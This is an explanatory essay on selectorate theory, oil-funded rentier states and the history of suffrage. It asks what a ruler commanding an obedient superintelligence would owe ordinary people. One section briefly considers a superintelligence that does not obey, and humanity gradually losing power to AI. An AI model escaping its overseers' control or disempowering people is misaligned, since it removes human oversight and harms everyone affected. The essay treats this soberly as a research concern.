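# Selectorate theory, oil-funded states and rulers who command a superintelligence

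## What does a ruler need other people for?

Every ruler in history has needed other people to do the work that pays for the state, to fight for it and to carry out its orders, and any of these people can cause trouble by refusing. Political scientists have studied this dependence through selectorate theory, which holds that how rulers govern depends on how many supporters they need to stay in power. They have also studied oil-funded states, whose rulers largely no longer need taxpayers because their money comes from oil. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of what would happen to everyone else if a ruler commanded machines that could replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and both bodies of research bear on it.

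One answer is that people can bargain with a ruler only if they have something to withhold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) comes close to this view. It argues that states have served human interests, so far as they have, mainly because they could not run without human participation, and that AI could end that need. The argument is plausible, but it deals only briefly with some difficult questions. A ruler with no use for soldiers might still need the consent of a few colleagues, and a ruler who needed nobody might still choose to treat people well. It therefore helps to specify what people supply to a ruler and which of them could remove the ruler from power.

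### Revenue, force and administration

Kulveit and colleagues look at three things citizens contribute to a state: tax revenue, the security apparatus and the legal system. If we widen the third to include all officials, we get three kinds of dependence, on revenue, force and administration.

Revenue comes from people who work and pay tax. They can hide income, strike, work less or leave the country, and most who do so are responding to bad conditions, not trying to topple anyone. A ruler who lives on taxes therefore has a selfish reason to keep conditions tolerable. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, build this into their model of government, in which healthy, informed and mobile citizens produce more and so generate more tax. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even collecting tax depends on widespread voluntary compliance,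 since no government can supervise every taxpayer.

Soldiers, police and intelligence officers supply force, and they can refuse to obey. Together they can overthrow the government or, often more easily, stay in barracks while others overthrow it. Individual members can also disobey, as when a conscript refuses to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government has to be careful how it treats the part of the population from which it recruits, because that part includes soldiers' families.

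A ruler's dependence on officials is less visible. The ruler depends on them to report what the harvest was, who owns which land and which colonel has been complaining, and to carry out decrees. Officials can withhold information or fail to carry out orders. A tax assessor can undervalue his neighbours' fields, a judge can read a harsh law mildly, and a ministry can lose a file for a year. Some officials also build a following of their own, which gives them bargaining power when the ruler wants to remove them.

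These kinds of dependence reinforce one another. Taxes pay the soldiers, soldiers enforce tax collection, and officials direct both the soldiers and the tax collectors. A ruler who finds a substitute for one group still needs the others. A ruler with oil revenue, for example, still needs people to guard the wells and distribute the money.

### Supporters and their rewards

Selectorate theory assumes that rulers want to stay in office. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow (2003) claim that the size of the selectorate and the size of the winning coalition capture most of what matters about a country's institutions. They concede that they give up detail and precision to keep the theory simple enough to cover monarchies, juntas and democracies.

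The selectorate consists of everyone with a say in choosing the ruler and a chance of joining the ruler's supporters. In a talk for Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita gave the citizens of a democracy, the shareholders of a company and the Saudi royal family as examples. Residents outside the selectorate are the disenfranchised, who usually pay for the ruler but have no part in choosing him.

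The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. It can be much smaller than it looks. The discussion under *Building Blocks of Politics*, a summary of the theory on the forum LessWrong, includes the four authors' example of a two-party parliament with one member per district. The prime minister needs the support of half the legislators, and each legislator needs about half the voters in a district, so the support of roughly a quarter of all voters is enough. In a military junta, the coalition might be a dozen generals and colonels.

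The selectorate and the winning coalition are harder to count without an agreed procedure for replacing the ruler. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson doubt that the two concepts are of much use in autocracies where formal institutions are missing or have no real effect on who rules next. This is a serious objection, because the theory is meant to apply to those regimes.

A ruler keeps the coalition loyal with two kinds of reward. Private goods, such as money, contracts and posts, go only to coalition members. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) describes how Kuwait's ruler in the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to its market value. Public goods, such as clean water and courts that enforce anyone's contracts, reach everyone. Satisfying a dozen generals with private goods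 is cheap, but satisfying ten million voters that way would be ruinously expensive, and most of the theory's predictions follow from that difference.

The same project can provide a public good to the people who use it and a private good to the official in charge. Beblawi notes that the Gulf governments of his day provided schools, hospitals and roads of decent and sometimes excellent quality, while a prince who headed a ministry could expect to take a share of what it spent on major projects.

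### Rent and the states that live on it

Rent, in the economist's sense, is income above what is needed to keep a resource in production. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $15 to find, pump and ship, including a normal return for the investors, and sells for $70. The other $55 is rent, and earning it took no work beyond what the $15 already paid for. Beblawi quotes Adam Smith, who held that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent is the result of high prices.

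A rentier state gets most of its revenue from foreign rents and little from taxing its own people. Beblawi's fuller definition has four conditions. Rent must predominate in the economy, which he admits is a matter of judgement, since every economy contains some. It must come from abroad, because a landlord class that lives on domestic rent still needs productive tenants. Only a few people can be involved in generating it, while the rest distribute or spend it. This excludes a country that lives off its beaches and sunshine, because most people there may have to work to earn that income. Finally, the government must be the main recipient of the rent. The Arab oil states of the 1980s easily met all four conditions. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports, and no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced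 and distributed it.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use a slightly wider category called free resources. "Free revenue" is a clearer name for this government income, which hardly depends on citizens' work. It includes foreign aid as well as oil rents, because aid also reaches the treasury whether or not citizens are healthy, educated or willing to work.

This leads to the political resource curse, the claim that resource wealth makes government less accountable or autocracy more durable. (The economic resource curse is a separate claim about slow growth.) Its proponents have in mind cases like a king who responds to calls for an elected parliament with an oil-funded pay rise for every civil servant. Beblawi argues that people who pay virtually no tax demand much less of a say in government. He supports this with the old slogan about taxation and representation and with observation of the Gulf,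 but he does not test it. Matthew Gray, a scholar of the Gulf states at the Australian National University, describes the standard argument as having two parts: rulers use rents to buy off discontent, and they also use them to pay for the police who suppress it. He considers the argument in this form simplistic.

Research on rentier states and selectorate theory developed separately. *The State in Oil Rentier Economies* (Abdulla, 1999) credits the economist Hossein Mahdavy with introducing the idea of the rentier state in 1970, to describe governments that depended on external rents and had very little connection to production in their own societies. Mahdavy concentrated on the state, and Beblawi and others later gave more weight to the economy around it. *The Rentier State* (Beblawi and Luciani, 1987) established the idea in Middle Eastern studies. It came out of a three-year project at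 the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a research institute in Rome, and collected studies of countries from Algeria to Iran, along with Giacomo Luciani's contrast between states that allocate income from abroad and states that must foster production at home. Selectorate theory came later, from formal political science. Scholars of authoritarian politics already used the word "selectorate" when Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, set out the argument about coalition size that they developed in a book a year later. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith brought the two literatures together by adding oil and aid to the selectorate model and asking how rulers with such income respond to the threat of revolution.

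### Useful people and essential supporters

People are useful to a ruler if their work makes the ruler richer or stronger, and essential if their defection would remove the ruler from power. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, all residents who work and pay tax are useful, but only the winning coalition is essential. A taxpayer who stops working shrinks the treasury a little, while a single coalition member who defects to a challenger brings down the ruler, because the coalition in the model is no bigger than it has to be. This is a simplification, since no real president loses office over one voter, but it captures the difference between useful and essential people.

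Leopold II, king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, shows that a ruler can depend on people's work without depending on their support. *The Logic of Political Survival* made him a standard example, and *Building Blocks of Politics* opens with him. In Belgium, his reign brought workers the right to strike, compensation for accidents and limits on child labour. For part of that time he also ruled the Congo, through a mercenary force. His agents there forced people to gather rubber and cut off hands when a village missed its quota. The Congolese labourers produced a fortune for him but had no say in whether he stayed in power. Their case shows that being useful to a ruler is weak protection, but it cannot show that coalition size made the difference, because colonial conquest, racism and distance from public scrutiny could also explain it.

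A ruler may also need the support of people who contribute little to running the state. A pensioner in a closely fought district pays little tax and does no military or administrative work, but a prime minister may try harder to win her vote than the vote of a surgeon in a safe seat.

Soldiers are harder to classify. A ruler can replace any one conscript, but the army as a whole can end his rule, and so can a general whose division will follow him. Bueno de Mesquita allows for this when he says that a coalition can consist of blocs, and it is sensible to count the general as essential because of the men he commands.

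Some people are dangerous to a ruler without being essential in the theory's sense. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, residents outside the coalition can join a revolution, and their chance of success rises when they are free to assemble, speak and read an uncensored press. A ruler therefore has reason to worry about a crowd of unemployed graduates in the capital, even though they contribute nothing to the treasury and belong to no one's coalition.

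### An AI that obeys

Whether AI could end this dependence is partly an engineering question. To isolate the political question, this section assumes that an obedient superintelligence exists, an AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all tasks and reliably follows the orders of its authorised commanders. Nobody has built such a system, and making one reliably obedient is an unsolved research problem. Kulveit and colleagues include the same caveat when they write that AI officials, "if successfully controlled", would neither build power bases of their own nor defy authority out of conviction.

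If the superintelligence didn't obey, the ruler would depend on a machine instead of on people, and the public's fate would depend on what that machine was inclined to do. Much of AI safety research deals with that danger. If we assume the machine obeys, the remaining danger comes from the people who give it orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a broader danger, in which all humans, including rulers, may lose power through many small steps that don't require superintelligence.

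Oil states are the nearest thing to a precedent, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as one, but the comparison is only partial. Oil frees a ruler from needing taxpayers, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the rulers of such states still spend to keep the military and the social elite loyal. No one has yet observed a state without human soldiers or officials, so any claim about one is an extrapolation.

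The difference between useful and essential people matters most here, because machines can take over someone's work without ending that person's hold over the ruler. If machines took over a country's farms, factories and offices, its ruler would have much less reason to keep the population healthy and educated, but the generals could still depose him. If machines then took over the army as well, a general whose influence rested on his troops would lose it. A colleague whose authorisation the machines required would keep his influence, however little work he did. An electorate without jobs would also keep its hold over the ruler for as long as the machines took orders only from a lawfully elected government.

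## Did rulers share power because they needed soldiers and taxpayers?

The fear that people who stop being useful will also lose their rights rests partly on a claim about history. Kulveit and colleagues hold that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and they cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in support. Scholars disagree about this, partly because they are explaining different events. Parliaments of nobles and merchants appeared centuries before labourers could vote, and the two developments may have had largely different causes.

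### Movable wealth and the first parliaments

In the best-known account, kings gave wealth owners influence over policy in exchange for money. Bates and Lien (1985) model this exchange in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. The ruler wants revenue, and the owners of wealth decide how much of their wealth he can tax. His revenue is the tax rate multiplied by that taxable wealth, so a higher rate can bring in less money if enough owners hide their wealth or send it abroad. He can persuade them to keep more of it taxable by adopting policies they like, and he will do so whenever he values the extra revenue more than the policy he gives up.

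Suppose merchants own silver worth 1,000 and the king taxes it at 20 per cent. If he also fights wars that ruin their trade, they ship 600 abroad and he collects 80 on the remaining 400. If he lets them veto such wars, they keep all of it at home and he collects 200. He gains by giving them the veto if the wars were worth less than 120 to him. Now suppose farmers own land worth 1,000, taxed at the same rate. They can't move it, so the king collects 200 whatever wars he fights, and he has no fiscal reason to consult them. Bates and Lien conclude that citizens may get better terms the more mobile their assets are.

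This explains why some owners of wealth gained influence, but it falls well short of explaining democracy. Bates and Lien present the model as an account of democracy's limitations as well as its origins, since it shows how particular parts of the private sector can gain control over public policy. A peasant might pay tax all his life and get nothing from the bargain, because he has no good way to withhold the payments the king needs.

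In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly shows that war forced rulers to find more money, and that how they found it depended on who had it. In the Italian city-states, merchants held most of the wealth and governed through their own councils. Russia had few merchants, so the crown gave landowners land and power over the peasants, which contributed to serfdom. It also built a large bureaucracy to extract revenue from the countryside. In England, the crown and the owners of capital were more evenly matched. The crown's need for money contributed to a settlement after the revolution of 1688, in which taxpayers accepted heavier taxes and the crown accepted a Parliament with real control over revenue.

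Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, disputes the bargaining account even for England. Medieval kings, she argues, ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to commit the people at home. This helped the king because a community could not later disown a tax that its representative had accepted. The community also had to pay its representative's expenses, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. Nobles had to attend because they held their land from the crown, and staying away from the king's court had long been a sign of rebellion.

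On this view, Parliament developed because English kings were strong. They could tax even their most powerful subjects, which gave those subjects a reason to organise and eventually impose limits on the king. In France, social groups had enough autonomy to bargain hard over taxes, and they resisted the king's demands, but the country as a whole never came to be governed through representation. Boucoyannis also points out that rulers who obtained consent through a parliament tended to collect more tax per head, which is odd if parliaments existed mainly to hold taxes down.

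Her argument counts more against the idea that weak and needy kings had to grant parliaments than against the idea that dependence mattered at all. She accepts that bargaining could win further rights once a parliament existed, and a king strong enough to tax his nobles still wanted their money.

Subjects could also restrain a ruler without gaining any share in government. *No Taxation without Administration*, a formal study of tax revolts, describes a crown that faces no institutional limits but doesn't know how wealthy its subjects are. Subjects who revolt signal to the crown that the burden has become too heavy, and the signal is more believable when they have little chance of winning. The crown then lowers its demands without giving the rebels a seat in a parliament.

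### Taxes and political demands today

Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, looked for the same link in modern data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He tested two versions of the claim. In the first, people object to taxes as such, so pressure to democratise should rise with the share of national income the government takes. In the second, people object to poor value, so the pressure should depend on how heavy taxes are relative to the services the government provides. Ross found support only for the second version. An autocrat can therefore also relieve the pressure by improving services instead of sharing power. Oil makes this easier because it pays for services without taxes.

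Comparisons between countries leave it uncertain whether taxation leads governments to widen participation, because a government might widen participation first to justify higher taxes later. An experiment in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, avoids this problem. The provincial government had lost a diamond-rich territory when the country's old provinces were split in 2015. Its revenue fell by 40 per cent, according to its finance minister, and the governor turned to a property tax that almost nobody had ever paid.

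Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studied the first round of collection, in 2016, for which the government picked 253 of the city's 431 neighbourhoods at random. Collectors went from door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for the money on the spot. Most owners owed about $2 for the year, roughly a day's income for the median household. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but hardly any did.

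The survey team could not work in one district because it was unsafe, so the main results cover 356 neighbourhoods. Collection raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. To measure political participation, Weigel recorded who attended town hall meetings with officials and who left an anonymous evaluation of the government in a drop box downtown. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in time and transport. Participation was still about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, an increase of 31 per cent. Weigel measured this an average of eight months after collection, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

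People on the register were more likely to take part, whether or not they had paid the tax. One resident complained that erosion was threatening the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel thinks bargaining explains the results best, since people who have not yet paid can still withhold the tax. He also finds signs that the campaign made the government look more capable, and so more worth lobbying. ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, notes that earlier case studies, surveys and cross-country comparisons also link taxes to political engagement.

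Weigel's study of Kananga is good evidence that taxation leads people to demand a say in government, but not that governments grant one. Weigel describes the government as democratic on paper and autocratic in practice, and the country's authorities cancelled elections in 2016 and 2017.

### Railways, conscripts and the vote

Rulers' need for soldiers is more likely than their need for taxpayers to have brought ordinary people into politics, because taxpayers who could move their wealth were mostly well off and soldiers mostly weren't. According to the mass-army thesis, governments that needed millions of men to fight had to offer them something in return, such as the vote.

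*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines when and why governments came to field so many soldiers, using data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before the railway, food limited the size of an army. Soldiers had to live largely off the land they crossed, so an army of a million would soon have starved. Trains removed this limit, and the telegraph made it possible to command forces that large.

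Wartime armies grew sharply after 1859, when France made the first major wartime use of railways in its Italian campaign. They grew in absolute numbers and as a share of the population, and the average wartime force was 5.7 times as large in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth. Armies shrank again after 1970, as missiles made it possible to hit distant targets precisely. When Onorato and colleagues added the length of each country's railways and its possession of cruise missiles to their analysis, these accounted for much of both shifts. They are more confident about railways than about missiles, because they have evidence that governments seldom built extra track in anticipation of war but no similar evidence for missiles.

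These findings count against the popular idea that the French Revolution created the mass army by turning subjects into citizens. Onorato and colleagues find no significant jump in army size across the great powers after 1789. The revolutionaries' call-up of 1793 was an emergency measure, and Napoleon went back to letting wealthy men buy replacements. *Drafting the Great Army*, a study of Napoleon's system, describes how his government forced tens of thousands of civilians into the army every year and soon ran into draft dodging. Napoleon badly needed these men, but he dealt with draft dodging mainly by compulsion.

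The First World War fits the thesis better. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, with a lower age limit for those who had served. Yet Onorato and colleagues point out that governments can put soldiers on an equal footing with other citizens without holding democratic elections. The Chinese Communists did so in the 1940s, when they abolished the privileges of landlords. Political rights also often came long after conscription. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Japan began conscripting men in 1873 but did not give all adult men the vote until 1925. The Netherlands also adopted universal male suffrage during the First World War, although it was neutral.

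The link between mass armies and progressive taxes looks firmer. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that mobilised for the First World War raised their top rates of income tax much more than countries that stayed out. Campaigners argued that a state which conscripted poor men to fight should also conscript the wealth of the rich. But many of those poor men could already vote, so the tax rises may be better evidence of what voters can obtain in wartime than of what a ruler will concede to people without a vote.

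### Concessions under threat of revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a different explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They start with a rich elite that controls the government and a poor majority that can sometimes threaten a revolution, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump. The elite could offer higher wages or cheaper bread, but everyone knows that the threat will pass and that the elite could then take these concessions back. Extending the vote solves this problem because it gives the majority control over future taxes and spending and is harder to reverse than a handout.

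To see why the temporary nature of the threat matters, suppose that a revolution would be worth 30 a year to the workers and that the elite can pay them at most 100 in any one year. If the workers can threaten revolt only one year in ten, and the elite pays only when they do, they receive 10 a year on average. They would do better to revolt while they can, unless the elite offers something more lasting. If they can threaten revolt every second year, they receive 50 a year on average, and money is enough to keep them quiet. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore the fact that people value money more when it comes sooner.)

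So a working class that is always a threat to rulers may get welfare payments without political power. Acemoglu and Robinson see something like this in imperial Germany, which had a strong socialist movement and an early welfare state but a government that did not answer to parliament.

This is hard to test using unrest within a country, because a debate about reform can itself bring people onto the streets. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore measured the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. They found that such events made suffrage reform at home more likely in Europe between 1820 and 1938. The Dutch king William II, for example, accepted a liberal constitution in 1848 as revolution spread from Paris, and reportedly said that he had turned from a conservative into a liberal overnight. But news of a revolution abroad spreads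 ideas as well as fear, which weakens the test.

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, elites shared power because they feared revolution, not because they depended on people's work. An unemployed weaver can join a revolution as easily as a skilled machinist. Soldiers willing to fire on revolutionaries protect the elite, and automated forces could make that protection much more reliable.

### Schools, parties and votes for women

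The political scientist Agustina Paglayan explains mass schooling as a way to keep order, although Kulveit and colleagues cite her when they treat it as a case of rulers investing in people they needed. *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) argues that governments turned to mass schooling when outbreaks of violence convinced them that repression and concessions would not be enough. Paglayan finds that primary schooling expanded after civil wars in Europe and Latin America. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government built up schooling in the provinces that had rebelled, to teach children to respect authority.

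Paglayan's earlier study of 109 countries, *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), shows that state-controlled primary schooling typically emerged about a century before democratisation. Autocrats did depend on their populations in these cases, but they wanted obedience and tried to teach it in schools without giving up any power.

Politicians have also extended the vote because they expected to gain from it. In 1867 a Conservative minority government in Britain passed a wider reform than the Liberal bill its party had helped defeat a year earlier, partly to outmanoeuvre its rivals. Crowds had torn down the railings of Hyde Park in the meantime, so the reform can be evidence of both party competition and fear of unrest. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, describe a motive that doesn't depend on a threat. When few people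 can vote, politicians win by doing favours for small groups. Most of the elite may prefer a larger electorate because it pushes politicians to compete by offering things like clean water and sewers.

Votes for women are especially hard to explain by rulers' dependence on soldiers or fear of revolution. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, after nearly 32,000 women signed a petition and with no revolution likely. Britain's 1918 reform, often credited to women's war work, set a minimum age of 30 for women and so excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. French women also worked through the war but did not get the vote until 1944. Campaigns, party calculations and changing ideas about who counts as a citizen better explain these differences.

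### How much dependence explains

Rulers' dependence on soldiers and taxpayers probably explains a good deal about why they consulted people with property, but rather less about why labourers and women got the vote. It seems to have helped people most when they could refuse a ruler's demands without suffering too much. A merchant could move his silver, while a serf who refused to pay faced a landlord backed by the state. Nobody has convincingly measured how much dependence contributed, and the cases differ so much that a single number might mean little.

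Rights can also outlast the need that helped create them. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age to 18, after campaigners argued that men old enough to be drafted for Vietnam were old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. This is only mildly reassuring, because the government still needed their work and taxes.

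## How does the number of supporters a ruler needs shape policy?

Historical rulers usually needed money, soldiers and political support at once, so it is hard to tell which need shaped their policies. Selectorate theory simplifies the problem by holding the ruler's aims and resources fixed and varying only the number of supporters he needs and the size of the group he can draw them from.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the idea with a ruler who has $1,000 to spend. If he spends it all on a public good, everyone in the country gets a benefit worth $20. If he needs only 10 supporters, he can instead give each of them $100 in cash, which they will prefer. If he needs 100 supporters, the cash comes to only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. The ruler's policy changes once he needs more than 50 supporters, even though his character and budget stay the same.

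The ruler in this example spends everything he has, but real rulers often keep a good deal for themselves. How much they can keep depends on what a rival could offer their supporters.

### Why supporters stay loyal

In each period, say a year, the ruler and a challenger each propose a coalition of W members and a package of rewards. The package contains g units of public goods, which cost p each, and z units of private goods for each member, which cost Wz in total. The package costs pg + Wz, which cannot exceed the government's revenue, R. Whoever wins keeps the money left over.

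The challenger needs to win over only one member of the ruler's coalition. He offers to spend all the revenue in the first year, since he gets nothing if he loses. If supporters cared only about that year, the ruler would have to spend everything too.

But supporters also care about what happens after the challenger takes power. He needs anyone who will help him take office, but once there he can replace them with people he likes better. Selectorate theory calls these personal preferences affinities, and they might come from friendship, a shared religion or similar political views. The ruler's supporters know that he favours them because he has already chosen them, but nobody knows whom the challenger favours until he takes over. The theory treats every possible ranking of the challenger's preferences as equally likely. If he needs W supporters and can choose from a selectorate of S people,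 each member therefore has a W/S chance of a lasting place in his coalition. If he needs 1,000 supporters and can choose from a million people, the chance is one in a thousand.

The loyalty norm is supporters' reluctance to defect because a new ruler might leave them out of the next coalition. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) shows its effect in a one-period version of the model without public goods. Suppose revenue is $1 billion and a ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 1 million. A challenger can promise $1 million to each of 1,000 supporters, but a defector has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving it, so the promise is worth $1,000 on average. The ruler can match it by paying each supporter $1,000, and he keeps 99.9 per cent of the revenue. In general, if revenue is R, the coalition has W members and the selectorate has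 S, he pays each supporter R/S and keeps R(1 − W/S).

This version understates how much a ruler must pay supporters to keep them loyal. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that it is slightly inconsistent to let the challenger commit to an amount but not to who will receive it. The full model removes the problem by having many periods. A defector is certain to receive the challenger's generous first-period reward and risks being left out only in later periods.

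### The survival condition

The model uses a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, to compare a reward now with rewards later. If δ is 0.5, a reward next year is worth half as much as the same reward today, and a reward the year after is worth a quarter as much. Getting the same reward every year, starting next year, is worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as getting it once today. That multiple is 1 when δ is 0.5 and 9 when δ is 0.9.

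Bueno de Mesquita and Smith value rewards by their square roots, so a supporter gets √g from public goods and √z from private goods. Each extra unit is therefore worth less than the one before, so rulers in the model offer a mixture of goods, while the ruler with $1,000 chose one or the other.

A supporter who stays loyal receives √g + √z every year. A defector receives the challenger's best offer for one year, which we can write as √ĝ + √ẑ. After that, the new ruler provides the same package as the old one did, but the defector gets the private part only with probability W/S. She gets the later public goods either way, so they drop out of the comparison. The ruler survives if

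√g + √z + [δ/(1 − δ)](1 − W/S)√z ≥ √ĝ + √ẑ

This is Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's condition for surviving a challenge from within the system. Their full model also includes taxes and the possibility of a revolt. If all the government's income is a fixed amount of free revenue and nobody can revolt, the condition becomes

√g + k√z ≥ √(R(1/p + 1/W)), where k = 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)](1 − W/S)

The right-hand side is the value of the challenger's best offer. The multiplier k measures the ruler's advantage in private goods. It would equal 1, meaning no advantage, if every member of the selectorate were sure of a place in the next coalition, and it grows as a lasting place becomes less likely or as supporters care more about the future.

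Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do not work out the ruler's share for this case, but a short calculation gives the most he can keep. It uses a general rule about square roots. If spending x on one good and y on another is worth a√x + b√y, the best way to divide a budget m is in the ratio a² to b², and the result is worth √(m(a² + b²)). For the ruler, a² is 1/p and b² is k²/W, so spending m is worth √(m(1/p + k²/W)). Setting this equal to the challenger's best offer gives

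m = R(W + p)/(W + k²p)

The ruler keeps the rest, which as a share of revenue is

p(k² − 1)/(W + k²p)

### Three coalition sizes

Suppose p is 1,000, δ is 0.5 and the selectorate has a million members. The table shows what happens to $1 billion of revenue when the ruler needs the support of half the selectorate, a thousand people or ten people.

| Coalition size | Ruler keeps | Public goods | Private goods | Private goods per supporter |
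|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 99.3% | 0.45% | $9 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 8.0% | 32% | $320,000 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.06% | 25% | $25 million |

With half a million supporters, giving each one a unit of private goods costs 500,000, while one unit of public goods costs 1,000 and reaches all of them. Both the ruler and the challenger therefore rely almost entirely on public goods. A supporter who defects has little to lose, because she will still have clean water and working courts if the new ruler drops her. This makes the loyalty norm weak, so the ruler has to spend nearly everything to match the challenger.

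With a thousand supporters, one unit of public goods costs as much as giving each supporter one unit of private goods. The challenger would split his budget evenly between the two. The ruler spends least by putting about four times as much into private goods as into public goods, because supporters who defect risk losing only the private goods. That risk lets him buy their support for less and keep 60 per cent of the revenue.

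With ten supporters, public goods almost disappear. The ruler's share rises to 75 per cent but would rise hardly any further if he needed only one supporter. This is because supporters have almost no chance of keeping their rewards under a challenger and, when δ is 0.5, the future matters to them as much as the present. The ruler therefore has to provide only half as much satisfaction each year as the challenger offers in his first. Since satisfaction rises with the square root of spending, this costs the ruler a quarter of what the challenger spends that year.

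Spending on public goods, the only rewards that reach people outside the coalition, falls from $993 million to $80 million and then to about $630,000, although the country is equally rich in all three cases.

The odds of joining the next coalition explain only part of the change. Suppose the ruler needs 1,000 supporters and has only 2,000 people to choose from. A defector then has an even chance of a lasting place, the same chance as when the ruler needs half a million supporters out of a million people. Yet the ruler can keep 38 per cent of the revenue with the smaller coalition, compared with 0.25 per cent with the larger one. This is because he rewards a small coalition with private goods, which supporters can lose, and a large one mostly with public goods, which they can't.

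These figures are upper limits on the ruler's share, because they assume he offers the cheapest package that meets the survival condition if every later ruler offers the same one. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's equilibrium, each ruler takes his successors' packages as given and divides his spending between public and private goods in the same proportions as the challenger would. This costs him slightly more, so he keeps about 0.2, 56 and 75 per cent of revenue in the three cases. The split between goods changes most in the middle case, where public goods get 22 per cent of revenue instead of 8. The general pattern is the same, but the percentages depend on numbers chosen for convenience and are not estimates for any real country.

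A ruler can keep much more revenue when his supporters are patient (when δ is high). If he needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of a million, he can keep about 10 per cent of revenue when δ is 0.1 and about 98 per cent when it is 0.9. Patient supporters put more weight on the steady income they would risk by defecting, so they accept less each year. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues contrast this with much of the research on cooperation, where patience usually helps people reach good outcomes.

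### Who wants which institutions

Rulers prefer a small winning coalition, which lets them rely on private goods, and a large selectorate, which makes each supporter easy to replace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that rulers would most like an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, where almost anyone could join the coalition but very few people do. The Soviet Union under Stalin fits this description. The tsars had drawn their senior officials mostly from the nobility, while Stalin could promote a peasant's son such as Nikita Khrushchev. Stalin's subordinates knew he could find replacements for them almost anywhere.

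People outside the coalition want it to be large, because rulers then provide public goods. They also benefit from a small selectorate. The ruler who needs 1,000 supporters and chooses them from 2,000 people spends 19 per cent of revenue on public goods. If he gives a million people a nominal vote but still needs only 1,000 supporters, that share falls to 8 per cent. His existing supporters now have more to fear from a change of ruler, so he can spend less on them, including less on public goods. According to the theory, a wider franchise helps ordinary people only if the ruler also needs more of them to stay in power.

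Enlarging the coalition leaves each member worse off because more people share the private goods, but it also helps them by weakening the loyalty norm and forcing the ruler to spend more. The first effect is stronger in small coalitions and the second in large ones, so members are worst off at an intermediate size. That size is about 2,000 members with the numbers used here, and 377 in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's own example, which includes taxes.

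Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this turning point to explain how a monarchy might open up. While the court is very small, the king and his courtiers agree that nobody else should join. If the court grows past the turning point, its members gain from letting in more people, while the king wants to shrink it again. Below the turning point, courtiers might welcome a smaller court, but only if they were sure of staying in it, which makes purges risky for a ruler.

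All these preferences apply when the winning coalition is no more than about half the selectorate. If a challenger needs more than that, the ruler can survive by keeping enough supporters to block him. In a selectorate of 100 where a challenger needs 90 supporters, the ruler needs to keep only 11. If the challenger needed 95, the ruler would need only six, and private goods would be even more attractive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that this may be why such systems are rare.

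The theory also predicts that autocrats last longer in office than democratic leaders, but this prediction needs an extra assumption, because in the basic model the ruler can always match the challenger's offer and so never loses power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a ruler with money left over can use it to reward supporters in a crisis. Rulers with small coalitions have the most left over, so they should survive crises more easily.

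### What the model assumes

Once rulers in the model are sure of staying in office, they want to control as much of the remaining revenue as possible. The model does not determine how they spend it. A ruler who keeps 60 per cent of revenue could spend it on palaces or hospitals and stay in office either way. A small coalition removes a strong incentive to govern well, but a ruler can still choose to do so.

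Supporters in the model are interchangeable because they all want the same things, receive equal private rewards and count equally towards the coalition. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, object that by ignoring differences in what people want, "the model assumes away politics itself". They argue that policy depends on who is in the coalition as well as on its size. A small group of exporters, for example, might want good ports and skilled workers, while a small group of landlords might want neither. Gallagher and Hanson point to South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, where narrow elites dominated politics while governments provided public goods and the economy grew quickly. These cases are a problem for the claim that small coalitions lead to poor public services, although a few exceptions would not refute a claim about what usually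 happens.

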